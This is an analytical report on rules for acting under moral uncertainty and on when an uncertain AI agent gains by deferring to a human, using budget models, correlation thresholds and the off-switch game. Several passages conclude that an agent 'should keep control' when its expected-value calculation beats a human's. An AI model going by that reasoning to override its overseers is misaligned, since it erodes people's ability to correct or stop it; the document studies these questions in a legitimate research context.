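Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to divide among three projects. Each project matters under only one candidate, and the credences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Assume first that returns are linear, so a candidate's score is the share x_i that its project gets. Each unit of money moved from the first project to the second loses 0.7 in expected value and gains 0.2. Maximising the weighted sum therefore puts the whole budget into the first project, for an expected value of 0.7 and a 30% chance that all of the money is useless.

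The Nash bargaining solution spreads the money. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should pick the agreement with the largest product of gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to moral theories by raising each gain to the power of the credence:

choose π to maximise Π (u_i(π) − d_i)^p_i

The number d_i is candidate i's score at the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the talks fail. In the budget example, a natural choice is zero for all three. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum of p_i × log x_i, which is largest when each share equals its credence. So the projects get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the budget, and the expected value is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

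An agent could also protect the worst-off candidate:

choose π to maximise the smallest u_i(π)

Each project then gets a third of the budget, for an expected value of 0.33. This guarantees a minimum score whichever candidate is right. The rule doesn't use the credences, which is attractive if the agent has little confidence in them. Robinson mentions a related "Rawlsian algorithm" for self-driving cars, which predicts what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know how they would fare in a crash. But ignoring the credences is also the rule's main fault, since a candidate with a credence of one in a million would get a third of the budget too. The rule also compares the candidates' utility levels, so adding a constant to one candidate can change the decision.

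Suppose instead that each project's score is the square root of its share, so the first part of the money does the most good. Maximising the weighted sum now also spreads the budget. At the best split, a little extra money adds the same amount to the weighted sum whichever project receives it, so √x_i is proportional to p_i and the shares are proportional to the *squares* of the credences. The expected value rises to √0.54, or about 0.73.

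| Rule | Split with linear returns | Expected value | Split with square-root returns | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest candidate | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Worst-off candidate | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.58 |

The weighted sum necessarily scores highest here because the expected values are themselves weighted sums, so we can't conclude from the table that it is the best rule. The table does show how much expected value the other rules lose. Splitting by credence loses 0.16 with linear returns but less than 0.03 with square-root returns. These losses matter for deference because a human can more easily improve on an agent using the Nash rule than on one using the weighted sum.

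### What bargaining costs

A large advantage of the Nash rule is that it doesn't need the candidates to share a common scale. Tripling a candidate's numbers multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Dividing a candidate into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original's. The rule also matches the way many donors give some money to each of two causes when they are torn between them.

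Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the Nash rule captures what donors who like to split their donations want. With linear returns, giving the whole budget to one project chosen at random, with chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has the same expected score under every candidate as splitting the budget in those proportions. The Nash rule therefore ranks the two equally, but most of these donors would presumably prefer the split. If they split because returns diminish, maximising the weighted sum already leads to splitting.

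A worse problem is that the answer depends on how the agent groups its decisions. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split evenly between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation choice matters far more, and a common-sense theory, under which the killing choice does.

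| Jenny's choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the two decisions together, the Nash rule picks the second row, which is nearly the best under both theories. If she takes them one at a time, she tosses a fair coin for each under that rule, so all four rows are equally likely and she averages 0 under both theories. The weighted sum gives the second row either way. Nobody can decide everything at once, so the Nash rule's dependence on how decisions are grouped is a serious fault in a rule for an agent.

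The right disagreement point is also unclear, since there are no actual negotiations between theories that could fail. It could be the worst available score under each theory, the result of following a theory drawn at random, or doing nothing. Bargaining can select the top option of a theory with 1% credence if the chosen point is terrible under the rival theory and only slightly bad under the theory itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. They think the best reason to resist this conclusion is that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism.

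### Shares and parliaments

An agent can also divide its resources without bargaining, by giving each candidate utility function a share x_i equal to its credence p_i. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this natural for a donor torn between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens at home. They note that some large philanthropists seem to do something similar.

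But many choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Even when the agent can divide its resources, the parts may cancel out. A donor who splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme leaves the world roughly as it was, even though buying malaria nets would do some good according to both of her theories.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more drastic example. Ten giraffes are trapped in mineshaft A and twenty canaries in mineshaft B, and water is rising. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Half-blocking both kills all the animals, and doing nothing saves some of each. The rescuer has equal credence in a theory that counts all the animals equally and a theory that counts a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe. The first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the others come from applying the rules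 with half-blocking as the disagreement point.

| Option | Animals count equally | Canary counts a quarter | Weighted sum | Nash product | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | **12.5** | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | **11.3** | 8 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules pick three different options, leaving out only the literal proportional split of the bricks. (In the story, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if the rescuer blocks neither shaft, which would make the scores 18 and 9. The weighted sum would then also favour blocking neither.) Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that each theory's representative must consider what the others will do, which leads them back to a form of bargaining.

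The *moral parliament* is another way to get the theories to cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006, and Newberry and Ord work out a detailed version. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes:

chance of option a = votes for a / all votes

Under this belief, even a large majority has reason to make a deal with a small party. The agent then adopts whichever option got the most votes, so a fringe option can't win by luck.

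In the square-root budget example, if every delegate votes for their own project, the lottery gives the candidates expected scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the delegates agree to split the money in those proportions, the scores rise to 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. With linear returns, the split and the lottery give the same expected scores, so the delegates have no reason to negotiate. Without a deal, the largest party wins the count and takes the whole budget.

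Newberry and Ord also argue that the weighted sum tends to miss middling options that are tolerable under every theory, and that a parliament can find them. This advantage is less clear for a single decision. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and each extreme option scores 1 under one theory and 0 under the other. Delegates who care about expected utility expect 0.5 from the lottery, so they would reject a compromise that scores 0.4 under both theories. They would accept one that scores 0.7 under both, but the weighted sum would choose it too. The parliament has more to offer when delegates can trade votes across decisions, conceding on those that matter little to them in return for support on those that matter more.

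But trading votes brings back Jenny's problem. A parliament that meets for each small decision can make a series of choices that is worse under every theory than some other series. A parliament that settles everything in a single session is impossible to simulate. Majority preferences can also be circular, as choices can be when an agent rescales its candidates for every decision. Newberry and Ord admit that working out the ideal procedure may be about as hard as working out ideal government.

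They point out that most of the other rules are also parliaments, with different procedures. Following the most likely theory gives the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible amounts to approval voting without tactical voting or deals. The weighted sum is *range voting*, in which every delegate honestly scores every option and the highest total wins.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

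Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, implemented two voting rules using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which lead to high scores. They placed their agents in small grids where a runaway trolley was heading for some number of people, X. The agent could divert the trolley into a single bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counted only harm the agent caused.

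Under both rules, the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote:

choose action a to maximise Σ p_i × V_i(s, a)

Here V_i(s, a) is theory i's vote for action a in situation s. In *Nash voting*, a separate program casts the votes for each theory and learns to vote so that the agent does what that theory favours. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to the bargaining rule.) Every program has the same budget of votes, for or against, over a whole run. In an example from slides by Lehman and Ecoffet, a theory with 20% credence has votes of 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, while a theory with 80% has votes of −0.5 and 1. The totals, weighted by credence, are −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

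*Variance voting* prevents tactical voting. The agent learns how good each action is under each theory, assuming the compromise will also govern its later actions. It then applies variance normalisation, averaging the variance over all the situations it might meet.

In the basic trolley problem, the stakes didn't affect the result of Nash voting. Each program cast all its votes for its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When a run contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second weren't known in advance, the programs saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the result. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the result in both cases.

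Ecoffet and Lehman then added a middle option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for the utilitarian theory, −4 for the deontological), divert the trolley into two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, even when the credences were nearly equal. Variance voting diverted it whenever the credences were close, and more often as X grew. Nash voting sometimes compromised if the programs had trained without knowing which theory they were competing against, so tactical voting at least partly explains why it otherwise almost never did.

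Variance voting did worse on the last test, which added a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever favour, scored at −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The button's presence led the agent to do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. In a rough calculation with five people on the track and the scales set from this one decision, the agent diverts the trolley without the button if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the button spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one death and five shrinks to 0.03 standard deviations, while the deontological gap is 0.22. The agent then needs a credence of about 89% to act. Nash voting was unaffected by the button, although its training often failed to converge.

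A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow puts the same limit on voting rules that Armstrong noted for normalisations. A voting rule must fail either Pareto or independence of irrelevant alternatives, unless one theory always decides or the rule uses chance. Variance voting fails independence, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect but have not proved that Nash voting fails Pareto. Their experiments use tiny grids and hand-written scores, so they are better evidence about the logic of the rules than about how either would perform in a realistic setting.

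### When the beliefs differ too

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can fail when the parties' beliefs differ. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

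Halving the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But no robot with fixed weights can follow it. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above two thirds, it gives Alice the whole cake, and if her weight is in between, it halves the cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

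The remedy is to let the weights move. After an observation o, each party's weight becomes

w_i × P_i(o)

where w_i is the starting weight and P_i(o) is the probability that the party gave to that observation. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they now stand at 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it. Critch and Russell prove that, with differing beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal only if it shifts the weights in this way and judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. The loser may regret having agreed to it, so the arrangement works only if both will stand by it afterwards.

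For a single agent with several candidates, this is ordinary updating on evidence. The proof treats the robot as if a coin toss had decided whether it was in Alice's world or Bob's, and the weights then change as credences would. If the factory agent expects to find spools of wire in the storeroom when the owner wants paperclips, but not when she wants thumbtacks, then finding wire should raise the weight of paperclips. An agent that fixed its weights on the first day would ignore that evidence.

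*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues for a different way of adjusting the weights, in which the agent takes account of circumstances when it combines theories. One reason is that consequentialist theories assume that the agent can predict what its actions will do. The paper shows that such an agent may choose an act that is worse than another under every theory, and regards this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. For example, act A might score 0.9 under one theory and 0.3 under another, while act B scores 0.8 and 0.2. If the consequences of A are hard to predict, the agent might give the first theory a weight of 0.2 when it judges A, but 0.8 when it judges B. A then totals 0.42 and B totals 0.68, although A is better under both theories.

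## How diversity changes the case for deferring

Whichever rule the agent uses, it ends up with one policy. To decide whether to defer, it has to compare what that policy would achieve with what a human would achieve by pursuing only the right utility function. The comparison below assumes for now that the human never makes a mistake but has less power than the agent. It also assumes that the agent maximises the weighted sum, because this gives the compromise policy its highest expected utility and so makes deferring hardest to justify. Any derivation or figure below without a named source is this report's own calculation, not a published finding.

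### The best average and the average best

An agent that makes only paperclips expects 40 useful boxes from the factory. An owner with equally good machines would make 100, whichever product was right. An equally powerful human who knows the right candidate can never do worse than the compromise on average, because

max_π Σ p_i × u_i(π) ≤ Σ p_i × max_π u_i(π)

The compromise is the policy with the highest average score across the candidates, weighted by the agent's credences, and that score is the *best average*. If the agent defers, the human picks the best policy for whichever candidate is right, so the agent expects the *average best*, which is the credence-weighted average of each candidate's highest score. The average best is at least as high as the best average, because no policy can score more under a candidate than that candidate's own best policy does, and weighting the scores by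 the credences and adding them up preserves this inequality.

The two sides are equal only if one policy is best under every candidate that has some credence. Otherwise, the gap between them is how much the compromise loses because of the candidates' diversity. In the factory, the gap is 60 boxes. Decision theorists call this gap the *expected value of perfect information*, the most that an agent should give up to learn which candidate is right.

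A weaker human can afford to lose part of this gap. Suppose she achieves a fraction k of the best score under every candidate, with zero set at what happens if nobody does anything. Deferring is better when k exceeds the *deference threshold*:

threshold = best average / average best

For the factory, this is 40/100, or 0.4.

The threshold also depends on how the agent has scaled its candidates. If a box of staples counts for two points instead of one, the best average is 60 and the average best is 130, so the threshold rises to 0.46. If a box of staples counts for a thousand points, the threshold is 0.998. The agent still has only 30% credence in staples, but it acts almost as if it were certain of them and would defer only to an owner nearly as productive as itself. So fanaticism distorts what the agent does and also removes its reason to let anyone else decide. The models below avoid this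 by giving every candidate the same scale.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a special case of the inequality in the off-switch game. The robot has one possible action, worth an unknown amount U to the human, and switching off is worth zero. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the proposed action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Deciding alone is worth at most the larger of zero and the average of U. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

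The robot's incentive to wait grows with the spread of its beliefs about U and shrinks as the average of U moves away from zero. If those beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, waiting gains 0.40 when the average is 0, 0.08 when it is 1, and less than 0.01 when it is 2. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is again 0.40.

In the game, the action produces the same result whether or not the human approves it first, so even a tiny gain from deferring is enough to justify it. Suppose instead that deferring reduces the action's value to a fraction k of the original. If the action's possible values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot should defer only if k is above 0.92. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the threshold to 0.72.

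### One budget and many projects

To see how much power the human needs when there are many candidate utility functions, suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and n equally likely candidates. Each candidate has its own project, and spending on it has no value under the others. All the projects have the same returns to spending, which are constant or diminishing.

Moving money from a well-funded project to a poorer one never lowers the average score, so the agent can't do better than an even split. The right project then gets 1/n of the budget, whichever one it is. A human with a budget of r would spend it all on the right project. She therefore beats the agent whenever

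r > 1/n

The exact shape of the returns doesn't matter, because the comparison is between two amounts of money going to the same project. With ten candidates, a human needs just over a tenth of the agent's budget.

The threshold differs depending on whether it is measured in resources or results. If a project's score is the square root of its funding, a tenth of the budget achieves 32% of the best possible score. The human at the threshold then has a tenth of the agent's resources but is about a third as effective as the agent would be if it knew which utility function was right.

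Deferring is harder to justify when the agent's credences are unequal. With linear returns, the agent puts its whole budget into the likeliest project and expects to score the largest credence, so deferring is better only if the human's budget, r, exceeds that credence. With square-root returns, the agent's best compromise has an expected score of √(Σ p_i²) and the human scores √r, so deferring is better only if r exceeds the sum of the squared credences.

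| Credences | Budget the human needs, linear returns | Budget the human needs, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.7, with 99 others sharing the remaining 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 100 candidates, equally likely | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from three candidates to a hundred barely changes the threshold if one candidate keeps 70% of the credence. Ecologists measuring the diversity of a forest with one common tree species and many rare ones also need more than a count of species. One measure they use is 1 divided by the sum of the squared proportions, which gives the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. By this measure, the hundred candidates in the third row count as about two.

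The formula gives too low a threshold if the agent lists the same candidate twice. Splitting the 0.7 candidate into identical halves of 0.35 lowers the calculated square-root threshold from 0.54 to about 0.30. The correct threshold is still 0.54, because both halves have the same project and every dollar spent on it counts under both. The agent therefore has to merge the copies before squaring.

A designer can make an agent more deferential by adding candidates that she doesn't believe in, but the agent may then defer when acting would be more useful. Suppose she persuades the factory agent that the owner is equally likely to want any of ten products. The threshold falls to 0.1, and the agent hands the factory to an owner who can make only 15 boxes. But the old order for paperclips still justified 40% credence in paperclips, so the agent would have produced 40 useful boxes on average by running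 the factory itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this trade-off in a version of their game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### A thousand things people might care about

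In practice, most guesses about what people want overlap, but the budget model assumes that no spending helps under two candidate utility functions at once. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, which might measure how well different parts of life are going. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the others, but not which 100. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on a variable raises it from zero to only about 14.

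There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose the 100 variables, and each gives a candidate utility function. These candidates overlap heavily, because all of them include the five known variables and any two share, on average, ten of their other 95. If they were as separate as the projects in the budget model, a human would need almost no money to beat the agent.

Suppose a variable's value is the square root of the money spent on it, which fits the post's figure, and the right utility function is the mean of the 105 variables that matter. An agent that considers only the five known variables spends 200 on each, and a human who knows all 105 could match its result with 1/21 of its budget. If the agent instead splits its budget optimally, spending a hundredth as much on each of the other thousand variables as on each known one, the human needs 1/7. The better split triples the budget she needs,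 even though the agent has learned nothing new about which variables matter.

The post also considers a fragile kind of value, where the score is the level of the lowest variable people care about. The agent can't safely leave out any variable, so it divides its resources equally among all 1,005. The human raises only the 105 that people care about, and so needs about 0.10 of the agent's resources to do as well. The post also makes some variables take forty times as many resources to raise. An agent maximising the mean almost ignores these. Under the fragile kind of value, the agent bets that people care about none of them when there are only a few. Once there are forty, the chance of that is under 2%, so the agent has to raise them all.

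### Measuring the overlap

A simple statistical model separates the number of candidate utility functions from how much they disagree. Suppose there are many policies and n equally likely candidates. Under each candidate, the policies' scores follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores under any two candidates have correlation c. If c is 1, the two candidates agree on everything, and if c is 0, the agent can't use a policy's score under one to predict its score under the other.

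The agent gives each policy the average of its n scores. The variance of this average has two parts: n terms of 1/n², one for each candidate, and n(n − 1) terms of c/n², one for each ordered pair of different candidates. They add up to

c + (1 − c)/n

The best of many draws from a bell curve lies a certain number of standard deviations above the average. For a thousand independent policies, that number is about 3.2. It is the same whether the agent is looking for the best average or an equally powerful human is looking for the best score under the right candidate, so it cancels when one result is divided by the other. To beat the compromise, the human must therefore achieve more than this fraction of the best available score, measured from the average policy:

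√(c + (1 − c)/n)

| Candidates | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Any number, at the limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Going from two candidate utility functions to a hundred cuts the threshold from 0.71 to 0.10 if they are uncorrelated, but hardly changes it if their correlation is 0.9. The threshold can't fall below √c, where c is the correlation, so even a modest correlation limits how far adding candidates can lower it. A thousand candidates with a correlation of 0.5 give the agent about as much reason to defer as two uncorrelated ones.

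Near-copies have the same effect. Suppose a list of a hundred candidates consists of fifty slight variants of "make paperclips" and fifty of "make staples". Variants of the same product have a correlation of 0.99, and candidates for different products have none. The threshold is 0.70, against 0.71 for a list with just one candidate of each kind. (For unequal credences, the sum of their squares replaces 1/n in the formula.)

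Opposed candidate utility functions instead lower the skill a human needs to be worth deferring to. If two equally likely candidates are exact opposites, every policy has an expected utility of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Any human who does better than the average policy is then worth deferring to, even if she is a weak optimiser.

### Agreement about the best policies

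Correlation across all policies can still mislead. With a hundred uncorrelated candidate utility functions and a thousand policies, the best compromise is only about 0.3 standard deviations above average, and the threshold is 0.10. Adding one policy that scores 2 standard deviations above average under every candidate raises the correlation by less than 0.005, but the agent can choose that policy, so the threshold rises to 0.62. Conversely, if the list contains hundreds of policies that would burn down the factory, the candidates' scores will be highly correlated even if the candidates disagree about every policy worth considering.

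Gaining resources often does well under every candidate utility function. *Convergent instrumental subgoals* are intermediate goals, such as getting money, that help with almost any final goal. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* argues that an AI could pursue these for its user without settling exactly what the user values. For example, an agent unsure about paperclips and staples could spend the year earning money for the factory owner. That raises the threshold for deferring about how to earn the money, but the candidates conflict again when someone has to spend it. The agent could therefore earn the money itself and defer to the human about how to spend it.

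Even the best way to gain power is only partly the same for everyone. In that post's example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel can absorb only one colour. If 60% of all the panels people buy absorb green light, an AI that can't find out what its user believes can spend 60% of her panel budget on green and 40% on blue. She then produces the same share of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns, though she would produce more if she had bought only the right panels.

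The human's power may also vary with the utility function. Suppose the factory owner can make 80 boxes of paperclips by hand but only 20 of staples or thumbtacks. If the agent defers to her, it expects 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 44 useful boxes, compared with 40 if it keeps control. If she can instead make 80 boxes of staples but only 20 of paperclips or thumbtacks, it expects 38 from deferring and should keep control. Her three outputs add up to 120 in both cases, but deferring is worth more when she is best at making the product most likely to be useful.

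How much the candidates overlap also depends on how much the agent can do. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares three accounts of wellbeing: having good experiences, getting what one wants, and having goods such as knowledge and friendship. The best choices today are similar under all three, because money, education and health help people whichever account is right. The best choices for a very advanced civilisation would differ greatly between accounts, because it could create beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friends, or whose wishes are all satisfied but who feel very little.

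In the statistical model, reducing the correlation among a hundred candidate utility functions from 0.9 to 0.25 lowers the threshold for deferring from 0.95 to 0.51. So an agent may have more reason to defer as its power grows. But that growth also makes the human less effective relative to the agent, and if her relative effectiveness falls faster than the threshold, the agent should keep control. Neither the model nor Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples show which falls faster.

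### Very different outcomes that are all adequate

Armstrong has argued that large differences between outcomes may not matter much. He imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of two utility functions:

U(q) = q × U_p + (1 − q) × U_h

U_p measures how well the AI fulfils people's preferences, and U_h measures their pleasure. As q varies from 5% to 95%, the AI produces very different futures. Near 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences unless doing so would make them unhappy. Near 95%, they get whatever they want unless it causes them great misery. Armstrong considers all these outcomes adequate. People would care where q lies, but few would risk the survival of the universe to move it within that range.

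He thinks that the danger lies at the extremes. With q near 0, people are happy, but their wishes no longer affect anything. With q near 1, they might get what they want and always be miserable. (If a pill could make people happy without getting in the way of their preferences, the AI could maximise both functions, and the trade-off would disappear.)

If Armstrong is right, a compromise between these two candidates scores well under both, so the agent has little reason to defer to anyone much less capable. A commenter asks why 5% is safe if values close to 0 are disastrous. If U_p is the right function and moving from q = 1 to q = 5% halves its score, then under U_p that loss is as bad as a 50% risk of destroying everything of value.

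We can test Armstrong's range with a budget that the AI divides between preferences and pleasure. If each score is the square root of its share, an AI with q at 5% spends only 0.3% of the budget on preferences, and U_p reaches about 5% of its maximum, which is hardly adequate if U_p is right. If returns instead level off so quickly that the first 1% of the budget achieves half of the maximum score, the AI spends 18% on preferences, and U_p reaches about 95% of its maximum. With the same q, Armstrong's claim fails in the first case and holds in the second.

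Returns that level off quickly also make the choice between agent and human matter less. With q at 50%, the agent funds the two equally, and a human needs more than half of the agent's budget to do better under either kind of return. But when returns level off quickly, the even split achieves 99% of the best score, so a human with as much power as the agent could add only 1%.

In his reply, Armstrong denies that any value of q is the true one. He thinks people have a collection of vague and partly contradictory preferences, and that losing one altogether hurts more than gaining another helps. So he thinks a mixture that gives each preference some weight, or a rule that protects the worst-served one, describes people better than any single preference. He concedes that this is still "a bit too handwavy" and that raising a weight from 1% to 5% might not mean much.

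This reply weakens the objection, but also the argument for deferring. If no candidate is the right one, the human can't know which one is right, so she loses the advantage that made up for her lack of power. A well-chosen mixture would then be the goal itself, rather than a compromise the agent makes out of ignorance. The human could still be a better judge of the mixture, but that claim needs separate support.

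Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay bears directly on whether returns level off. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1, and use gambles to define the values of other futures. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction. The commenter's comparison with a 50% risk follows the same logic. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if many likely futures score above 0.5 under it, and *fussy* if very few do.

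They argue that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Using the resources of all those galaxies would not be enough either, since the best uses probably produce far more value than ordinary good ones. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best, and includes a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

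Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and goods and bads count separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can spoil a vast and otherwise excellent future. The easygoing versions set a low limit on humanity's contribution and subtract the bads from the goods before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible. Under one of them, a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of equally large bads cancel out, and adding one pleasant solar system makes the total mostly great.

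Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion free and happy people who do no serious harm, can be used to calculate a threshold for deferring. The utopia scores 0.8 under each of two views with an upper limit on value, and 0.0001 under a view without one. If an agent gives the three views equal credence, the utopia's average score is 0.53. An agent with no better compromise should therefore defer to a human who could achieve more than 53% of the value of the best feasible future under whichever view is right. This threshold assumes that the best feasible future is worth the same under all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it should probably count for more under the view without a limit, which would lower the utopia's average score and might lead the agent to follow that view.

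They also suggest that the value of the future may be a *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A compromise that scores 80% on each of five factors would then achieve only 33% of the maximum value. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03.

These arguments count against Armstrong's claim for very large decisions, such as how to use a galaxy. They are weaker for a factory, where one more box of staples soon makes little difference. People may also hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers aimed for flight. If the right utility function is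 a narrow target, a human who can aim at it has a large advantage over a compromise, provided she has enough power to reach it.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises a broader doubt about whether a mixture of roughly correct utility functions is safe to optimise if each one is unsafe on its own. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure hard. Averaging helps when the functions go wrong in different places, because a policy that exploits a flaw in one gains little under the others, but it doesn't help with a flaw they all share.

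In a comment under Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Wei Dai wrote that an AI that permanently optimises a vague mixture could waste most of the universe on things that people might value but don't. Wei Dai added that people could prevent this if they were able to shut the AI down before it used up much of the universe, but that its safety would then depend mostly on their ability to do so. Armstrong replied that a known loss can be worth accepting to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong function, especially if human values have diminishing returns.

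## How human error changes the answer

The agent should defer to the factory owner who makes 60 boxes by hand because all her boxes contain the right product. Suppose she sometimes misreads her order book and spends the year making the wrong product. If the chance of that mistake is 20%, the agent expects 48 useful boxes from deferring, which still beats the 40 it expects from making paperclips itself. If the chance is 40%, it expects only 36 from deferring and should keep control.

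How much human error the agent should tolerate depends on how much utility it is likely to lose by acting on its own best guess. The off-switch game is convenient for working this out because the human is as powerful as the agent and can fall short only through bad judgement.

### Act, switch off or wait

The robot in the game has three options. It can act, which gives the human a utility of U, a value only she knows. It can switch itself off, which gives her a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow or stop it.

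If she is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options. To see how much better it is, let G be the sum of all the positive values U might take, each multiplied by its probability. Let L be the same sum for the negative values, with the minus sign dropped. Acting is worth G − L, and waiting is worth G, because she stops every bad act. So waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Neither number can be negative, and the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two:

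incentive to wait = min(G, L)

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the robot's beliefs. Even a robot that is 99% sure the act is good prefers to wait, but only slightly, because L is then small.

The proof assumes that the human's choice depends on U. If lightning, rather than a person, sometimes hits the switch, the act goes ahead with probability p regardless of its value. Waiting is then worth p(G − L), which lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it can't beat the better of the two. The robot therefore has no reason to leave the switch exposed to lightning, although it does have a reason to leave it within the human's reach.

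A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, since either G or L is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational, and even then it is only as good as doing the right thing at once. If there is any chance that she will make a mistake, waiting is worse.

### How often she can be wrong

Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Then G is 2.4 and L is 1.2. Acting is worth 1.2, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 2.4.

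Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. She lets through a good act with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

2.4 × (1 − e) − 1.2 × e = 2.4 − 3.6e

This is more than 1.2 as long as e is below one third. The general formula for the highest error rate at which deferring still pays is

min(G, L) / (G + L)

This limit is at most one half, which it reaches when the robot expects acting and switching off to be equally good. In that case, a human who does slightly better than a coin toss is worth deferring to. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the act is worth +4 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, the human can be wrong at most 3.8% of the time.

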